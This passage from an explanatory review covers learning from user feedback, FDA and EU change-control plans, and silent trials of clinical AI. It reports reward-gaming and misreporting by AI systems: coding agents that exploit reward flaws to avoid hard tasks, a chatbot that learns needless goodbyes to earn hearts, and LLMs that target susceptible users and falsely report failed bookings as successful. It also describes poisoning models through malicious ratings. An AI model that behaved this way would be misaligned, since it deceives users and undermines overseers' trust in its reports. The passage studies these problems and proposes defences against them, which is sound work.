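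Both exploits let Composer avoid a hard task without penalty. Tab is deliberately not penalized for making no suggestion, because a wrong guess interrupts the developer. Composer's users, however, have asked for work, so avoiding it is a failure.

A single reward can also fail to reflect small faults. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, published in May 2026, notes that one bad tool call among hundreds barely affects the reward for a whole task. The company now inserts a short hint at the point of the mistake, such as a list of available tools, and records how the hint changes the model's probabilities for its next words. It then trains the model to give similar probabilities without the hint.

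### Whether real users expose exploits

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more to exploit, since every step from data collection to the reward calculation can contain a flaw. But they argue that exploits are harder to sustain there than in a simulation. A model that cheats in a simulator gets a higher score, whereas real users want their work done and are less forgiving. They add that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it makes the model better by definition.

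The definition is correct but doesn't help much, because exploits arise when the reward doesn't match what users want. The company's examples don't support the argument well either. Users' behaviour had already rewarded the needless questions before monitoring caught them. Composer 2.5 also found exploits in simulated tasks, such as recovering deleted code from leftover files, and monitoring caught those too. The difference between live and simulated training therefore seems smaller than Jackson and colleagues suggest.

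Han and colleagues provide a better test, since they trained Meta's chatbot partly to earn more hearts and then tested it on real users. They made three versions, weighting the predicted chance of a heart at 0, 0.1 or 0.3 alongside fixed weights for helpfulness and safety, and randomly assigned users to them. Each version received at least a million prompts.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
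|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive hearts in the training data. The version trained with the highest weight on hearts learned to close conversations for no reason, sometimes saying goodbye turn after turn. Real users still gave it the most hearts, so a company that chose versions by hearts alone would have released the one that most clearly exploited them.

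The 9.7% gain is somewhat uncertain because Han and colleagues assigned users at random but calculated the error as if every prompt were independent, although one person may send many. This probably matters less for the 28% gain, which is larger.

Before this experiment, the model that predicts hearts had looked very reliable. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none of which had trained on the model's predictions, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts in live tests. Even after the chatbot was trained on these predictions, the model correctly predicted which version would get more hearts, but the assumption that more hearts meant a better chatbot was wrong.

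Cursor's claim is more plausible for coding than for casual chat, because a developer has a task in mind and will often notice when it isn't done. The claim is weakest where users can't see the failure before they respond, as with a security flaw or a missing warning.

### Language models that single out susceptible users

An average can also hide harm to a few people. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot with safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by other LLMs. In each round, they collected ratings on the current version and used them to train the next one.

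In one setting, the chatbot acted as a therapist for users who wanted to do something harmful, such as returning to drug use. Some users rated it highly if it encouraged them to go ahead, while others preferred sound advice. When only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and encourage them, while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. The result held even when those users were no longer described as gullible.

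In another setting, a booking tool always failed. Users couldn't see the error and gave poor ratings when the chatbot admitted the failure, so it learned to say the booking had succeeded. Williams and colleagues then had another LLM remove harmful conversations from the training data. The chatbot stopped lying but began to talk users out of making the booking at all, which is harder to detect. Mixing in conventional safety data also did little for the therapy chatbot, even when it made up 75% of the training data.

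Standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) often missed the problem, with scores hardly changing after training. In the version with 2% susceptible users, the scores did not differ from the original model's. Continued safety training improved the scores without removing the harmful behaviour. Williams and colleagues recommend inspecting flagged outputs from the conversations used in training, because general tests may not contain the cues that trigger the behaviour.

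All the users were simulated, and the researchers chose settings where they expected trouble. They describe one setting, in which a harmful choice leads to a good experience, as unrealistic. Similar behaviour also appeared in the Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters. The experiments show that this kind of training can produce targeting, but not how often that happens in real products.

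Later research makes parts of the result more credible. In Han and colleagues' live test, hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The analysis grouped conversations by purpose, so it couldn't show whether the chatbot treated susceptible people differently. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) includes a real conversation in which a user praised answers that broke the model's safety rules, and training on that praise would reinforce those answers.

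Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model towards answers people prefer. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains mathematically how this can make a model agree more often with users' false beliefs. The increase occurs if such agreement is more common among the highly rated answers than among the model's answers in general. Suppose 30% of a model's answers to questions based on a mistake endorse the mistake, but 50% of the top-rated ones do. Training towards the top-rated answers then raises the model's rate above 30%, even if most raters are honest. According to the paper, OpenAI's account of its April 2025 update to GPT-4o is consistent with this explanation.

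### Malicious feedback

Some users may rate answers dishonestly. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a user who can only write prompts and rate the answers could change what a model tells everyone else. The experiments used two models with about seven billion parameters and mixed malicious ratings with normal ones. When 10% of 2,000 training examples were malicious, one model chose a false statement about an invented animal 51% to 65% of the time on multiple-choice questions, up from 5%. Its score on a general knowledge test barely changed.

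The number of malicious ratings mattered more than their share. In an experiment with false financial news, the model chose the false answer 34% of the time before the attack and 73% of the time with 100 malicious ratings among 10,000 normal ones. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the malicious ratings all push the model in the same direction, while normal ratings concern other things and don't counteract them. If so, a popular service can't rely on its honest users' ratings to offset an attack.

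The effect was usually weaker when the model had to write its own answer. False claims appeared only after far more malicious feedback, and in only 16% of answers even when half of 10,000 examples were malicious. However, the model produced insecure code in 60% of open-ended tasks with the original 200 malicious examples. Commercial services may also have protections that the experiment lacked. The risk is lower for a hospital, which knows who its nurses are, than for a public chatbot, whose provider often knows little about the people who rate it.

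### Learning from takeovers

A rating measures how well a system acted but doesn't show what it should have done. In robotics, a supervisor can come closer to showing this by taking control and finishing the movement.

The simplest way to teach a robot is to record an expert's movements and train the robot to copy them. Small mistakes can then build up. The recordings cover only situations that the expert reached, so one slip may leave the robot somewhere unfamiliar, where it is more likely to slip again. Suppose that it makes its first error with a small probability ε at each step of a task with T steps, and never recovers. The expected number of bad steps is then roughly

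ε(T + (T − 1) + … + 1) ≈ εT²/2

With ε = 0.001 and T = 200, the robot would take about 20 bad steps, and about four times as many on a task twice as long. If it could recover within five steps of each error, it would take only about 5εT bad steps, or one.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) proposed DAgger, a method that teaches a robot to recover from its own mistakes. The robot acts, the expert labels each situation it reaches with the right action, and the engineers add these labels to all the earlier data and retrain. After several rounds, the data include situations that the robot's mistakes led to. But the expert has to label many situations, often without being in control of the robot.

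*UniIntervene++* (2026) describes several later methods that learn from interventions. In HG-DAgger, the supervisor decides when to take over, whereas ThriftyDAgger uses measures of novelty and risk to determine this. Sirius treats a takeover both as a correction and as evidence of how much the person trusts the robot, and weights the data accordingly. RLIF gives the robot a negative reward when the person steps in, so the person's correction doesn't have to be good.

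*Q-OIL* (2026) supports RLIF's caution. Eight people supervised a simulated robot on three tasks and tended to step in when it stopped making progress. The human's action scored higher than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, on a reference measure of how well each action would turn out. A takeover is therefore better evidence that something was going wrong than of what the robot should have done. *ROVE* (2026) likewise treats takeovers of humanoid robots as mixed in quality, and *Human-in-the-loop Online Rejection Sampling for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) tries to keep poor corrections out of the training data.

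Two recent trials on physical robots suggest that corrections help anyway. The company Physical Intelligence reports in *π*0.6* (2025) that its robots used practice, demonstrations and expert takeovers to learn to fold laundry in real homes, assemble boxes and make espresso. On some of the hardest tasks, the method more than doubled the work done in a given time and roughly halved the failure rate. The company combined several kinds of data, so these figures don't isolate the effect of takeovers.

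*Training in Deployment* (Gu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-armed robot that learned four tasks, including inserting a screwdriver bit and folding a towel. A supervisor took over when necessary while training ran in the background. The system prepared a new version after every five successful attempts and switched versions only between attempts. On the bit task, it trained on 41 successful attempts totaling 21.6 minutes, and the supervisor was in control for 3.69% of that time. Training for each task took less than an hour.

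The robot then made 20 attempts at each task without help. On average, it got further through all four tasks than the original robot or one trained on a similar amount of extra demonstrations. It did about as well as a robot that collected the same kind of data but was updated only afterwards. On any task, the two differed by at most two completed attempts out of 20, which could easily be chance. Updating during the session made improvements available sooner but did not clearly make them larger.

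Recording who performed each action seems to have helped. The robot completed 32 of 40 stages (80%) of the bit task with these labels, 26 (65%) without them, and 27 (67.5%) when it learned only from the human's actions. With so few stages, the evidence is thin.

Gu and colleagues discarded every failed attempt, which they acknowledge may bias the data. The robot can't exploit the omission as Composer did, because it copies recorded actions and has no reward to maximise. But it may learn little about situations from which neither it nor its supervisor recovered.

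### Practical rules for using feedback

The hospital should usually give the most weight to the slowest signal it can wait for. The ward alert can learn mainly from patients' outcomes and use nurses' responses to find warnings that are correct but useless. If the engineers add a faster signal, they should start with a small weight and stop raising it when another measure gets worse. For future work, Han and colleagues suggest counting a heart only if the answer also scored well for helpfulness. This would prevent a very pleasant answer from making up for being unhelpful, which a weighted sum allows.

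Engineers should also keep at least one important measure out of the reward, so they have an independent way to notice exploits. For the ward alert, this could be the share of deteriorating patients who received no warning. Engineers should scrutinize any rule for discarding records as closely as the reward, because Composer's broken calls began with such a rule.

A missing response should count as unknown until the outcome has had time to occur and be recorded. The ward alert predicts 24 hours ahead, and in the organisation that Kopanitsa studied, outcomes took up to three more days to appear in the records. A monthly update should therefore leave out roughly the last four days of warnings and include them the next month. Otherwise, the engineers would label some patients as stable only because the record of their transfer was late.

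People should read samples of the feedback and of the outputs it rewards. If a model treats 2% of users badly, a random sample of 100 conversations has about a 13% chance of including none of those users (0.98¹⁰⁰), and a sample of about 150 is needed to bring that chance below 5%. Reviewers may also fail to recognise a harmful case. It is therefore worth sampling more heavily from vulnerable groups and from conversations flagged by automatic checks, while keeping some of the sample random in case those checks are wrong. On the ward, clinicians could review accepted and dismissed warnings without seeing what the nurse did.

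To limit malicious feedback, a service can cap how many ratings each account contributes to an update. With a cap of five, an attacker needs twenty accounts to supply a hundred ratings. The service should also look for groups of accounts that push the same claim, and test each candidate version for false facts and insecure code as well as general ability. If the service records which ratings went into each version, it can remove the bad ones after an attack and retrain from a version that was not trained on them.

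## Fixing the limits of change before release

Once the hospital has chosen which feedback to train on, it must decide what an update may change. If the engineers decide this month by month, they can easily end up judging each candidate version by whatever it happens to do well. A change plan guards against this by setting the permitted changes and their tests before release.

For medical devices in the US, such a plan also has legal force. Manufacturers normally need the FDA's authorisation before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. In *Predetermined Change Control Plans*, Carvalho, Mascarenhas and colleagues (2025) count 53,315 applications to change the 1,678 devices that had passed through the FDA's most demanding route by the end of 2024, or about 32 per device. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined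 Change Control Plan* (2024), a law of December 2022 lets a manufacturer skip the new application if the agency has already authorised a plan that covers the change. Carvalho and colleagues found such plans for only 15 of the 1,016 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by the end of 2024.

### The three parts of an FDA plan

The FDA's August 2025 edition of *Marketing Submission Recommendations* recommends that a plan describe the changes, the methods for making and testing them, and their likely impact. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, add that the guidance covers labelling, quality-system duties and the changes that still need a new application. In the 2024 edition, the FDA explained at length what each part of the plan should contain.

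The first part, the description of modifications, lists every planned change, the reason for it, and how often updates are expected. The FDA recommends listing a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. Suitable changes include retraining on new data of the same kind, accepting input from another model of scanner, and improving performance for a subgroup of the patients the device already serves. The device's intended use has to stay the same.

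The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, evaluate the result and release it. The manufacturer chooses the measures, statistical tests and pass marks in advance, and compares each retrained model with both the original device and the latest version. If a model fails, the manufacturer records the failure and does not release the model. It may repeat the test only if an investigation traces the failure to something unrelated to the plan. Without that condition, a manufacturer could keep testing until a poor model passed by luck.

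The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and their combined effect. The last two are especially important for an adaptive system. Retraining the ward alert and adding a new laboratory test to its inputs might each be safe alone. But if the laboratory often returns that test late, each retrained version may depend more heavily on a value that is missing when nurses need the warning.

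### Automatic updates, local versions and labels

The 2024 edition also covers updates that software makes without human review. The FDA said it would consider plans that include such updates, but noted that they add complexity and suggested that manufacturers set boundaries on what the software may change. For example, software might be allowed to move the ward alert's threshold only between 18% and 22%. Manufacturers can also automate the decision to accept a candidate. The FDA encourages manufacturers to discuss such arrangements with it before applying, so they can't assume that it will authorise them.

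Updates may also differ between sites, as long as the plan explains which local conditions justify the difference. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, the manufacturer of a program that recommends ventilator settings retrains it for patients with a particular condition and releases the new version only at the sites where it applies. Local versions can suit their patients better, but they require more testing. If ten hospitals each retrained their own alert monthly, they would produce 120 candidate versions a year, and each hospital would have fewer cases for testing its own.

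The FDA recommends that manufacturers tell users on the label that the device uses machine learning and has an authorised plan, and that updates may change its performance, inputs or use. After an update, the manufacturer should describe what changed, how well the device now performs and what data support this. The label should describe the version the user has, including any local changes, and leave out changes that are only planned.

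If the plan lists a change and the work followed the protocol, the manufacturer documents the change and releases it. If the plan lists the change but the manufacturer used a different method, the manufacturer will probably need to submit a new application. In a second version of the ventilator example, the plan allowed retraining, but the manufacturer couldn't release the change under the plan because it had to replace the reference standard, its way of establishing the right answer. Changes that the plan doesn't list are subject to the ordinary rules.

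The guidance is not binding, but manufacturers must follow an authorised plan. Departing from the plan generally makes the device "adulterated and misbranded" under US law, and the FDA can respond with seizure or a court injunction.

### A short plan for the ward alert

Another of the FDA's examples closely resembles the ward alert. Software in an intensive care unit sounds an alarm when it detects that a patient is becoming unstable. Its plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms, provided that sensitivity (the share of true cases the software detects) stays within a fixed margin of the original version's. After one round of retraining, the model can also predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer needs a new application to claim this ability, because the plan contains no method for testing predictions.

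The hospital can draw a similar line for its alert:

| Part of the plan | Entry for the ward alert |
|---|---|
| Permitted change | Engineers may retrain the parameters once a month to reduce false warnings. The inputs and the 20% threshold stay the same |
| Forbidden change | The alert may not predict deterioration over 48 hours instead of 24, even if a candidate appears to do this well |
| Data | Engineers train on records at least four days old and count a transfer to intensive care within 24 hours as deterioration. The reference set holds 1,000 patients who deteriorated and 9,000 who did not |
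| Acceptance rule | Sensitivity must be less than 2 percentage points below that of the original version and of the current one, with 95% confidence. False warnings must fall, also with 95% confidence |
| Release | Every ward receives the same version on an announced date, with a version number on the screen and a note of what changed |
| Main risk | A version that warns less often may miss more patients. Engineers check geriatric and surgical patients separately and keep the previous version ready |

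To apply the sensitivity rule, the engineers run both versions on the n patients in the reference set who deteriorated. Let b be the number that only the candidate detects and c the number that only the original detects. The change in sensitivity, d, and its approximate standard error, SE, are

d = (b − c)/n

SE = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

The candidate passes this comparison if d − 1.645 × SE is above −0.02. With the factor 1.645, a candidate that is truly 2 points worse has about a 5% chance of passing.

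Suppose the original detects 900 of the 1,000 patients. One candidate detects 20 that the original missed but misses 25 that the original detected. Its sensitivity is 0.5 points lower, and the lower limit is about −1.6 points, so it passes. A second candidate also detects 20 that the original missed, but it misses 30 that the original detected. Its measured loss is 1 point, but the lower limit is about −2.2 points. It fails because the engineers can't be confident that its true loss is smaller than the margin.

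Clinicians should choose the margin, since it sets how many more missed patients are acceptable in return for fewer false warnings. On wards where a hundred patients deteriorate each month, a margin of 2 percentage points allows up to two more missed patients a month.

Comparing each candidate with the original version prevents small losses from building up. If the engineers compared each candidate only with its predecessor, twelve updates that each lost half a percentage point could all pass, and sensitivity would fall from 90% to 84% within a year.

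The plan should also limit how many candidates the engineers may try. If they tested twelve that were all truly 2 points worse, and the results were independent, the chance that at least one passed would be about 46% (1 − 0.95¹²). Results on a shared reference set are not independent, so the real chance would differ, but it could still be far above 5%.

Sometimes the hospital will be unable to follow its own protocol. Suppose it opens a high-dependency unit, which now takes patients who would once have gone to intensive care. A transfer to intensive care no longer identifies the same patients, so the engineers should stop updating the alert until they have written a new plan.

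### Fibresolve's second version

The company IMVARIA has already used such a plan for Fibresolve, which analyses chest CT scans to help doctors distinguish idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a scarring disease of the lungs, from similar conditions. The FDA authorised the first version in 2024, together with a change plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes the update that followed.

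The first version used only the scan. The second adds another model that also takes the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. If any of these is missing, the system uses the first version, as it did for 29 of the 300 patients in the test.

The new version had to meet the same two endpoints as the old one, a sensitivity above 30% and a specificity above 80%. Specificity is the share of patients without IPF whom the system correctly classifies. The plan also required evidence that neither measure had fallen by 10 percentage points or more.

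Both versions analysed the same 300 patients, of whom 83 had IPF. The new version detected three more cases and raised three fewer false alarms, which increased sensitivity from 41.0% to 44.6% and specificity from 86.6% to 88.0%. The 95% confidence interval for the change ran from −1.2 to +9.1 points for sensitivity and from −0.5 to +3.7 points for specificity, so the update comfortably met the 10-point rule but did not show a statistically significant improvement.

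Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues don't report the results of the tests of sensitivity against 30% and specificity against 80%. Across all 300 patients, the lower ends of the confidence intervals were 34.4% for sensitivity and 83.0% for specificity, which suggests that the new version met both endpoints. The evidence is weaker for the 137 patients with thin-slice diagnostic scans, the kind IMVARIA designed the system for. In this group, specificity was 84.5%, but the confidence interval, 76.0% to 90.4%, includes the 80% threshold.

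A 10-point margin also seems wide for a system that detected only 41% of cases. The fixed minimum of 30% limits how far the detection rate can fall, which is a good reason to have both kinds of rule. In patients with well-preserved lung function, both versions detected only 11.8% of cases, so the additional inputs did not help detect the mild disease that is hardest to see.

IMVARIA had also validated the first version on these 300 patients, whose records date from 2005 to 2018. Reusing them made the comparison precise and spared the company a new clinical study, but it can't show how the update performs on today's patients. The team also lists IMVARIA among its affiliations. The second version was a single planned change, trained on the same group of patients as the first. Fibresolve therefore shows that one update can be made under a plan, but it is not an example of monthly learning from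 operators.

### Updates under EU law

Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, an AI system that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, counts as high-risk if device law requires an outside body to assess it. The ward alert would probably count as high-risk if a company sold it, because device law usually requires such an assessment for software that informs diagnosis or treatment.

Article 3(23) of the Act defines a substantial modification as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the legal requirements. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the Act's high-risk requirements or alter its intended purpose. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, but for systems that continue to learn, it exempts changes to the system and its performance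 that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation.

An update to the alert would not count as a substantial modification if it follows the monthly retraining and tests described in the documentation. Extending the prediction to 48 hours probably would count, because it changes what the alert is for.

The Act defines "substantial", but the definition gives no measure of when a change affects compliance. A provider can't tell from it whether losing half a point of sensitivity would be enough. Carvalho and colleagues are therefore partly right to complain that the term isn't clearly defined. Article 96 requires the European Commission to write guidelines on the subject.

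For systems that keep learning, Article 15(4) of the Act also requires developers to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence future inputs, and to take measures against any such feedback loops. The ward alert could enter such a loop if it rarely warned about one group of patients, since nurses would then examine those patients less often and record fewer signs of trouble for the next version to learn from. Testing only overall sensitivity could miss this, so the ward plan also checks some groups separately. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* (Khan and Saeed, 2026) recommends logging model versions, inputs, outputs and overrides, which would help engineers trace such a loop.

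A medical system built on a general-purpose model can change without any action by the hospital, because the model's provider may retrain the model. A change plan should therefore name the exact version of any outside model and treat a replacement as a new candidate.

The timetable and the division between AI law and device law are still changing. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which the EU adopted in July 2026, postponed the AI Act's high-risk requirements for medical devices to August 2028. It also lets the Commission limit particular requirements of the Act where device law gives equivalent protection (Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues, 2026, *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*). The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to adopt the necessary acts. Lawmakers rejected a broader proposal to stop applying the Act's high-risk obligations directly to medical devices, but they could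 return to it.

In December 2025, the Commission proposed a separate reform that would add change plans to medical device law. It was still a proposal on 26 August 2026, and Freyer and colleagues expect it to be adopted in 2027 or 2028. Until then, an update can satisfy the AI Act's exemption for planned changes and still need a new assessment as a medical device. Freyer and colleagues say the cost of reassessment often leads manufacturers to leave their models unchanged after release.

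A hospital that builds the alert for its own use may avoid that assessment. Current device law exempts in-house devices under certain conditions, one of which is that no equivalent product is on the market. The reform would let hospitals share such devices in some circumstances and keep using them for ten years after an equivalent appears. Freyer and colleagues worry that in-house AI could then stay in routine use for long periods without the outside review that commercial products receive. If nobody outside the hospital will check updates to the alert, a written plan matters more, and someone other than the engineers who train the model should approve it.

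### A stricter line in aviation

Aviation regulators have been more cautious about learning in operation. In 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, which covers models that learn offline and stay frozen once approved but excludes those that keep learning in operation. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* the same year. The roadmap distinguishes "learned" AI, which is static in use, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing, and treats their safety assurance as separate problems.

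The ward alert would count as learned under this distinction, because each monthly version stays fixed while nurses use it. An aircraft manufacturer could likewise collect data in flight and retrain a model on the ground. EASA's guidance is about approving a particular frozen model, whereas in medicine the FDA can authorise a range of future versions together with the tests they must pass. The caution in aviation is understandable, since a bad update could affect every aircraft that carries it and a crew may have only seconds to respond.

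### Changes that nobody foresaw

Freyer and colleagues welcome change plans but think the main problem remains unsolved. A plan covers only changes that the manufacturer can anticipate when it applies, and anticipating changes to innovative AI is often impossible. They add that, in the US, a plan's flexibility has depended on what the regulator will accept. They think plans can't accommodate diagnostic models that learn continuously, or agents that consult a changing database such as PubMed, an index of medical research. Their affiliations include Philips, which makes medical devices.

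Their objection is sound for new functions but less convincing for continued training on the same task. The ward plan fixes the task and the test and allows any parameters that pass, so it doesn't have to predict next month's parameters. The FDA's 2024 edition allows for devices that continuously adapt to new data, so a diagnostic model that keeps learning could in principle have a plan. Its manufacturer would still have to show that the automatic tests catch serious errors quickly enough.

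Excluding changes that nobody foresaw is safer because the existing tests may not cover them. If the ward alert began to recommend drug doses, it could still pass its sensitivity test, but the hospital would have no reference cases for doses and no agreed limit on errors. The FDA takes a similar view of most changes to a device's indications for use (the conditions and patients for which it is authorised), because it would find it difficult to judge their safety in advance.

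Fixing the limits of change before release can delay useful improvements. In the FDA's intensive care example, patients would have to wait for a useful prediction that the model could already make. Freyer and colleagues want European authorities to specify what evidence and monitoring a change outside the plan needs, and when it requires reassessment. They also see a use for regulatory sandboxes, in which manufacturers test adaptive systems under supervision for a limited time, but these are too small to be a general route to market.

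Developers can make some open-ended systems fit a plan by giving up a little flexibility. An agent that searches PubMed could use a dated copy of the database, and the hospital could test each new copy as a candidate version before the agent uses it. With monthly copies, the agent would be at least a few weeks behind the latest research. That is acceptable for most questions about treatment, but the hospital would need a faster channel for urgent safety warnings.

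## Testing silently before operators see the output

With a change plan in place, the hospital can start the silent trial, in which the ward alert runs on live patient records but nurses don't see its warnings. Patients get the same care as they would without the alert, so a bad version harms nobody, and the engineers can compare the alert's predictions with patients' outcomes.

Campanella, Croken and colleagues (2026), in *STEP*, describe software for running silent trials in pathology. They cite a review that found 75 silent evaluations of medical AI in 16 countries. According to *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, terminology and reporting vary widely and no formal guidance exists, so a hospital has to work out the details for itself.

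### Setting up the trial

The alert should read the same data feed that it will use after release, and at the same times. Last year's database is a poor substitute because staff have since filled gaps and corrected mistakes. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* (Yan, Guo and colleagues, 2025) points out that vital signs often have one timestamp for the measurement and another for its entry into the record. If a nurse takes a blood pressure at 14:00 and enters it at 15:30, a model trained on measurement times learns to rely on the reading from 14:00, but the live program won't receive it until 15:30.

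The program should store its predictions where ward staff won't see them. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, a model scored every adult inpatient every 15 minutes, and the scores went into the health record without appearing on clinicians' screens. The same model version ran throughout. Logging the exact warning a nurse would have received also helps, as the healthcare provider Penda did in the "shadow mode" that *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes.

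Someone who reviews the hidden warnings may notice a patient in danger, so the hospital needs a rule for this. The reviewer should tell the ward, and that patient's data should then be analyzed separately, because the trial has influenced the patient's care.

The people who record outcomes shouldn't see the predictions either. Seeing a predicted risk of 85% could sway a reviewer who has to judge from the notes whether a patient deteriorated. This is less of a concern for transfers to intensive care, which are taken directly from admission records.

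The hospital should decide beforehand what the alert must achieve to leave the silent stage, for the same reason that it sets the tests in its change plan in advance. *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (2026) also recommends naming a clinical owner and a technical owner, preparing a rollback procedure and documenting unresolved risks.

### How long to run it

Yan and colleagues say that the length of a silent trial depends on how often the outcome occurs and how far ahead the model predicts. As a rough minimum,

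T ≥ n/r + W + D

where n is again the number of cases needed (here, patients with the outcome), r is their daily rate, D is the delay in recording outcomes and W is the prediction window.

Suppose the ward alert detects about 90% of the patients who deteriorate. To measure that rate to within 5 percentage points, the hospital needs about 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.05² ≈ 138 such patients. If a hundred patients deteriorate each month, this takes six weeks, plus four days for the last outcomes to occur and appear in the records. If a third of these patients are geriatric, measuring the rate equally precisely for geriatric patients alone takes more than four months.

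A longer test can also reveal slow changes. *From prediction to practice* reports a 13-month silent test of a model that predicts which patients will miss an MRI appointment. Its AUROC was 0.61 on 5,882 appointments, down from 0.65 in validation. Prostate scans rose from 2–3% of appointments in the training years to 5% during the test. Staff had also become more likely to record the reason for an appointment, and the model's most predictive input came from that field. A test of a few weeks might have shown that the appointments differed from the training data, but not that they were still changing.

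### Failures a silent trial can find

Many failures are unrelated to the model's accuracy. Campanella and colleagues list eligible cases that the software never identifies, unavailable slides, failed computing jobs and results that arrive too late to use. Their software therefore logs each case from discovery to result, along with the model version. The ward alert needs a similar log of every eligible patient, including those the program doesn't score. If the program scores only 90% of eligible patients and detects 90% of the deteriorations among them, it detects about 81% of all deteriorations, assuming that the patients it skips are equally likely to deteriorate.

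The number of alerts also matters, and a silent trial counts them on live data, rather than estimating them, before anyone has to respond. In a hypothetical example that Yan and colleagues use to help clinicians choose a threshold, a low threshold catches 75% of the outcomes but produces about 49 alerts a month, a third of them correct. A much higher threshold produces about seven alerts a month, half of them correct, but catches only 19% of the outcomes.

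Engineers should test the warnings as well as the scores behind them. Many hospitals mute repeated alerts for a time so that staff don't tire of them. When *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* simulated muting, the model's AUC fell to 0.53, barely better than chance. Early false alarms, common in patients who later developed sepsis, had probably muted the alerts that would have come at the right time.

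A correct warning can also come too late. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) recommends comparing when a risk first crosses the threshold with when staff recognised the problem. If the ward alert relies on a blood test that doctors order only when they are already worried, it may predict deterioration well but add little to what they already know.

### The hydronephrosis trial

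A silent trial at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto uncovered a failure that the earlier test had missed. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model for infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of one or both kidneys caused by poor drainage of urine. Some cases resolve without treatment, while others involve an obstruction that needs surgery. The model estimated the probability of obstruction from two ultrasound images of a kidney. For training, a kidney counted as obstructed if the patient eventually had surgery to relieve the obstruction. Kwong and colleagues hoped the model would spare infants invasive tests and speed up surgery for those who needed it.

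They measured the model mainly by its AUC, which in this context is another name for AUROC. The letters stand for "area under the curve". Each possible threshold gives one sensitivity and one false-alarm rate, and plotting these pairs for all thresholds produces the curve. The area under it equals

AUC = (pairs ranked correctly + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs

where each pair consists of one obstructed and one unobstructed kidney. Suppose two obstructed kidneys score 0.7 and 0.3, and three unobstructed ones score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The model ranks five of the six pairs correctly, so the AUC is 0.83. Perfect ranking gives 1, and guessing gives about 0.5.

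The original data contained 1,643 kidney examinations from 294 patients. The model reached an AUC of 0.90 on a random fifth of this data. From August to December 2020, a separate research team ran it on new patients while the clinical team treated those patients as usual, without seeing the predictions. The AUC was 0.50 on 523 new examinations, and the model classified every kidney as obstructed.

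The reported confidence interval was 0.50 to 0.50, whereas random scores on this many kidneys would typically give an interval of about 0.44 to 0.56. An interval this narrow suggests that the model was giving almost every kidney the same score, as if it could no longer read the images.

Kwong and colleagues suspected three causes. The new patients were younger, with a mean age of 35 weeks instead of 61. The right kidney accounted for 42% of the obstructed cases, up from 36%. And the new images were PNG files, some of them unprocessed, whereas the original ones were processed JPEGs. The team first gave the model each patient's age and the side of the kidney, which hardly helped. Putting the new images through the original processing steps wasn't enough either. The AUC recovered only when they also saved the processed images as JPEGs and loaded them again.

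They then retrained the model on the original data and the data from the first silent trial, and tested it in a second silent trial with 711 examinations.

| Test | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random fifth of the original data | 0.90 | 92% | 69% |
| First silent trial, original model | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| Age and side added | 0.51 | 100% | 0% |
| Images re-saved as JPEG, without age and side | 0.84 | 99% | 26% |
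| Images re-saved as JPEG, with age and side | 0.85 | 98% | 32% |
| Second silent trial, retrained, without age and side | 0.92 | 99% | 52% |
| Second silent trial, retrained, with age and side | 0.91 | 97% | 54% |

Kwong and colleagues present all three changes as issues they corrected, but their figures suggest that the file format mattered by far the most. The earlier test couldn't have caught the format problem, because its images came from the same collection as the training images.

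The AUC also makes the recovery look more complete than it was. Specificity was still well below the original 69%, and since few kidneys in the second trial were obstructed, about four in five positive results would have been false alarms. The team had set the threshold to detect 90% of obstructions, but the model detected at least 97%, so a higher threshold might give a better balance between missed obstructions and false alarms, though the team would need new patients to test it. They also treated repeated scans of the same patient as independent, which probably makes the results look more precise than they are.

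### Two recent silent trials

Other models have changed much less in silent use. In *Real-world deployment of a fine-tuned pathology foundation model*, Campanella, Kumar and colleagues (2025) tested EAGLE, which predicts from an ordinary microscope slide whether a lung tumour has an EGFR mutation. Doctors need to know this to choose the first drug, but a rapid laboratory test for it uses up scarce tissue. Under the proposed workflow, a very low or very high EAGLE score would replace the rapid test, and the laboratory would still test tumours with scores in between.

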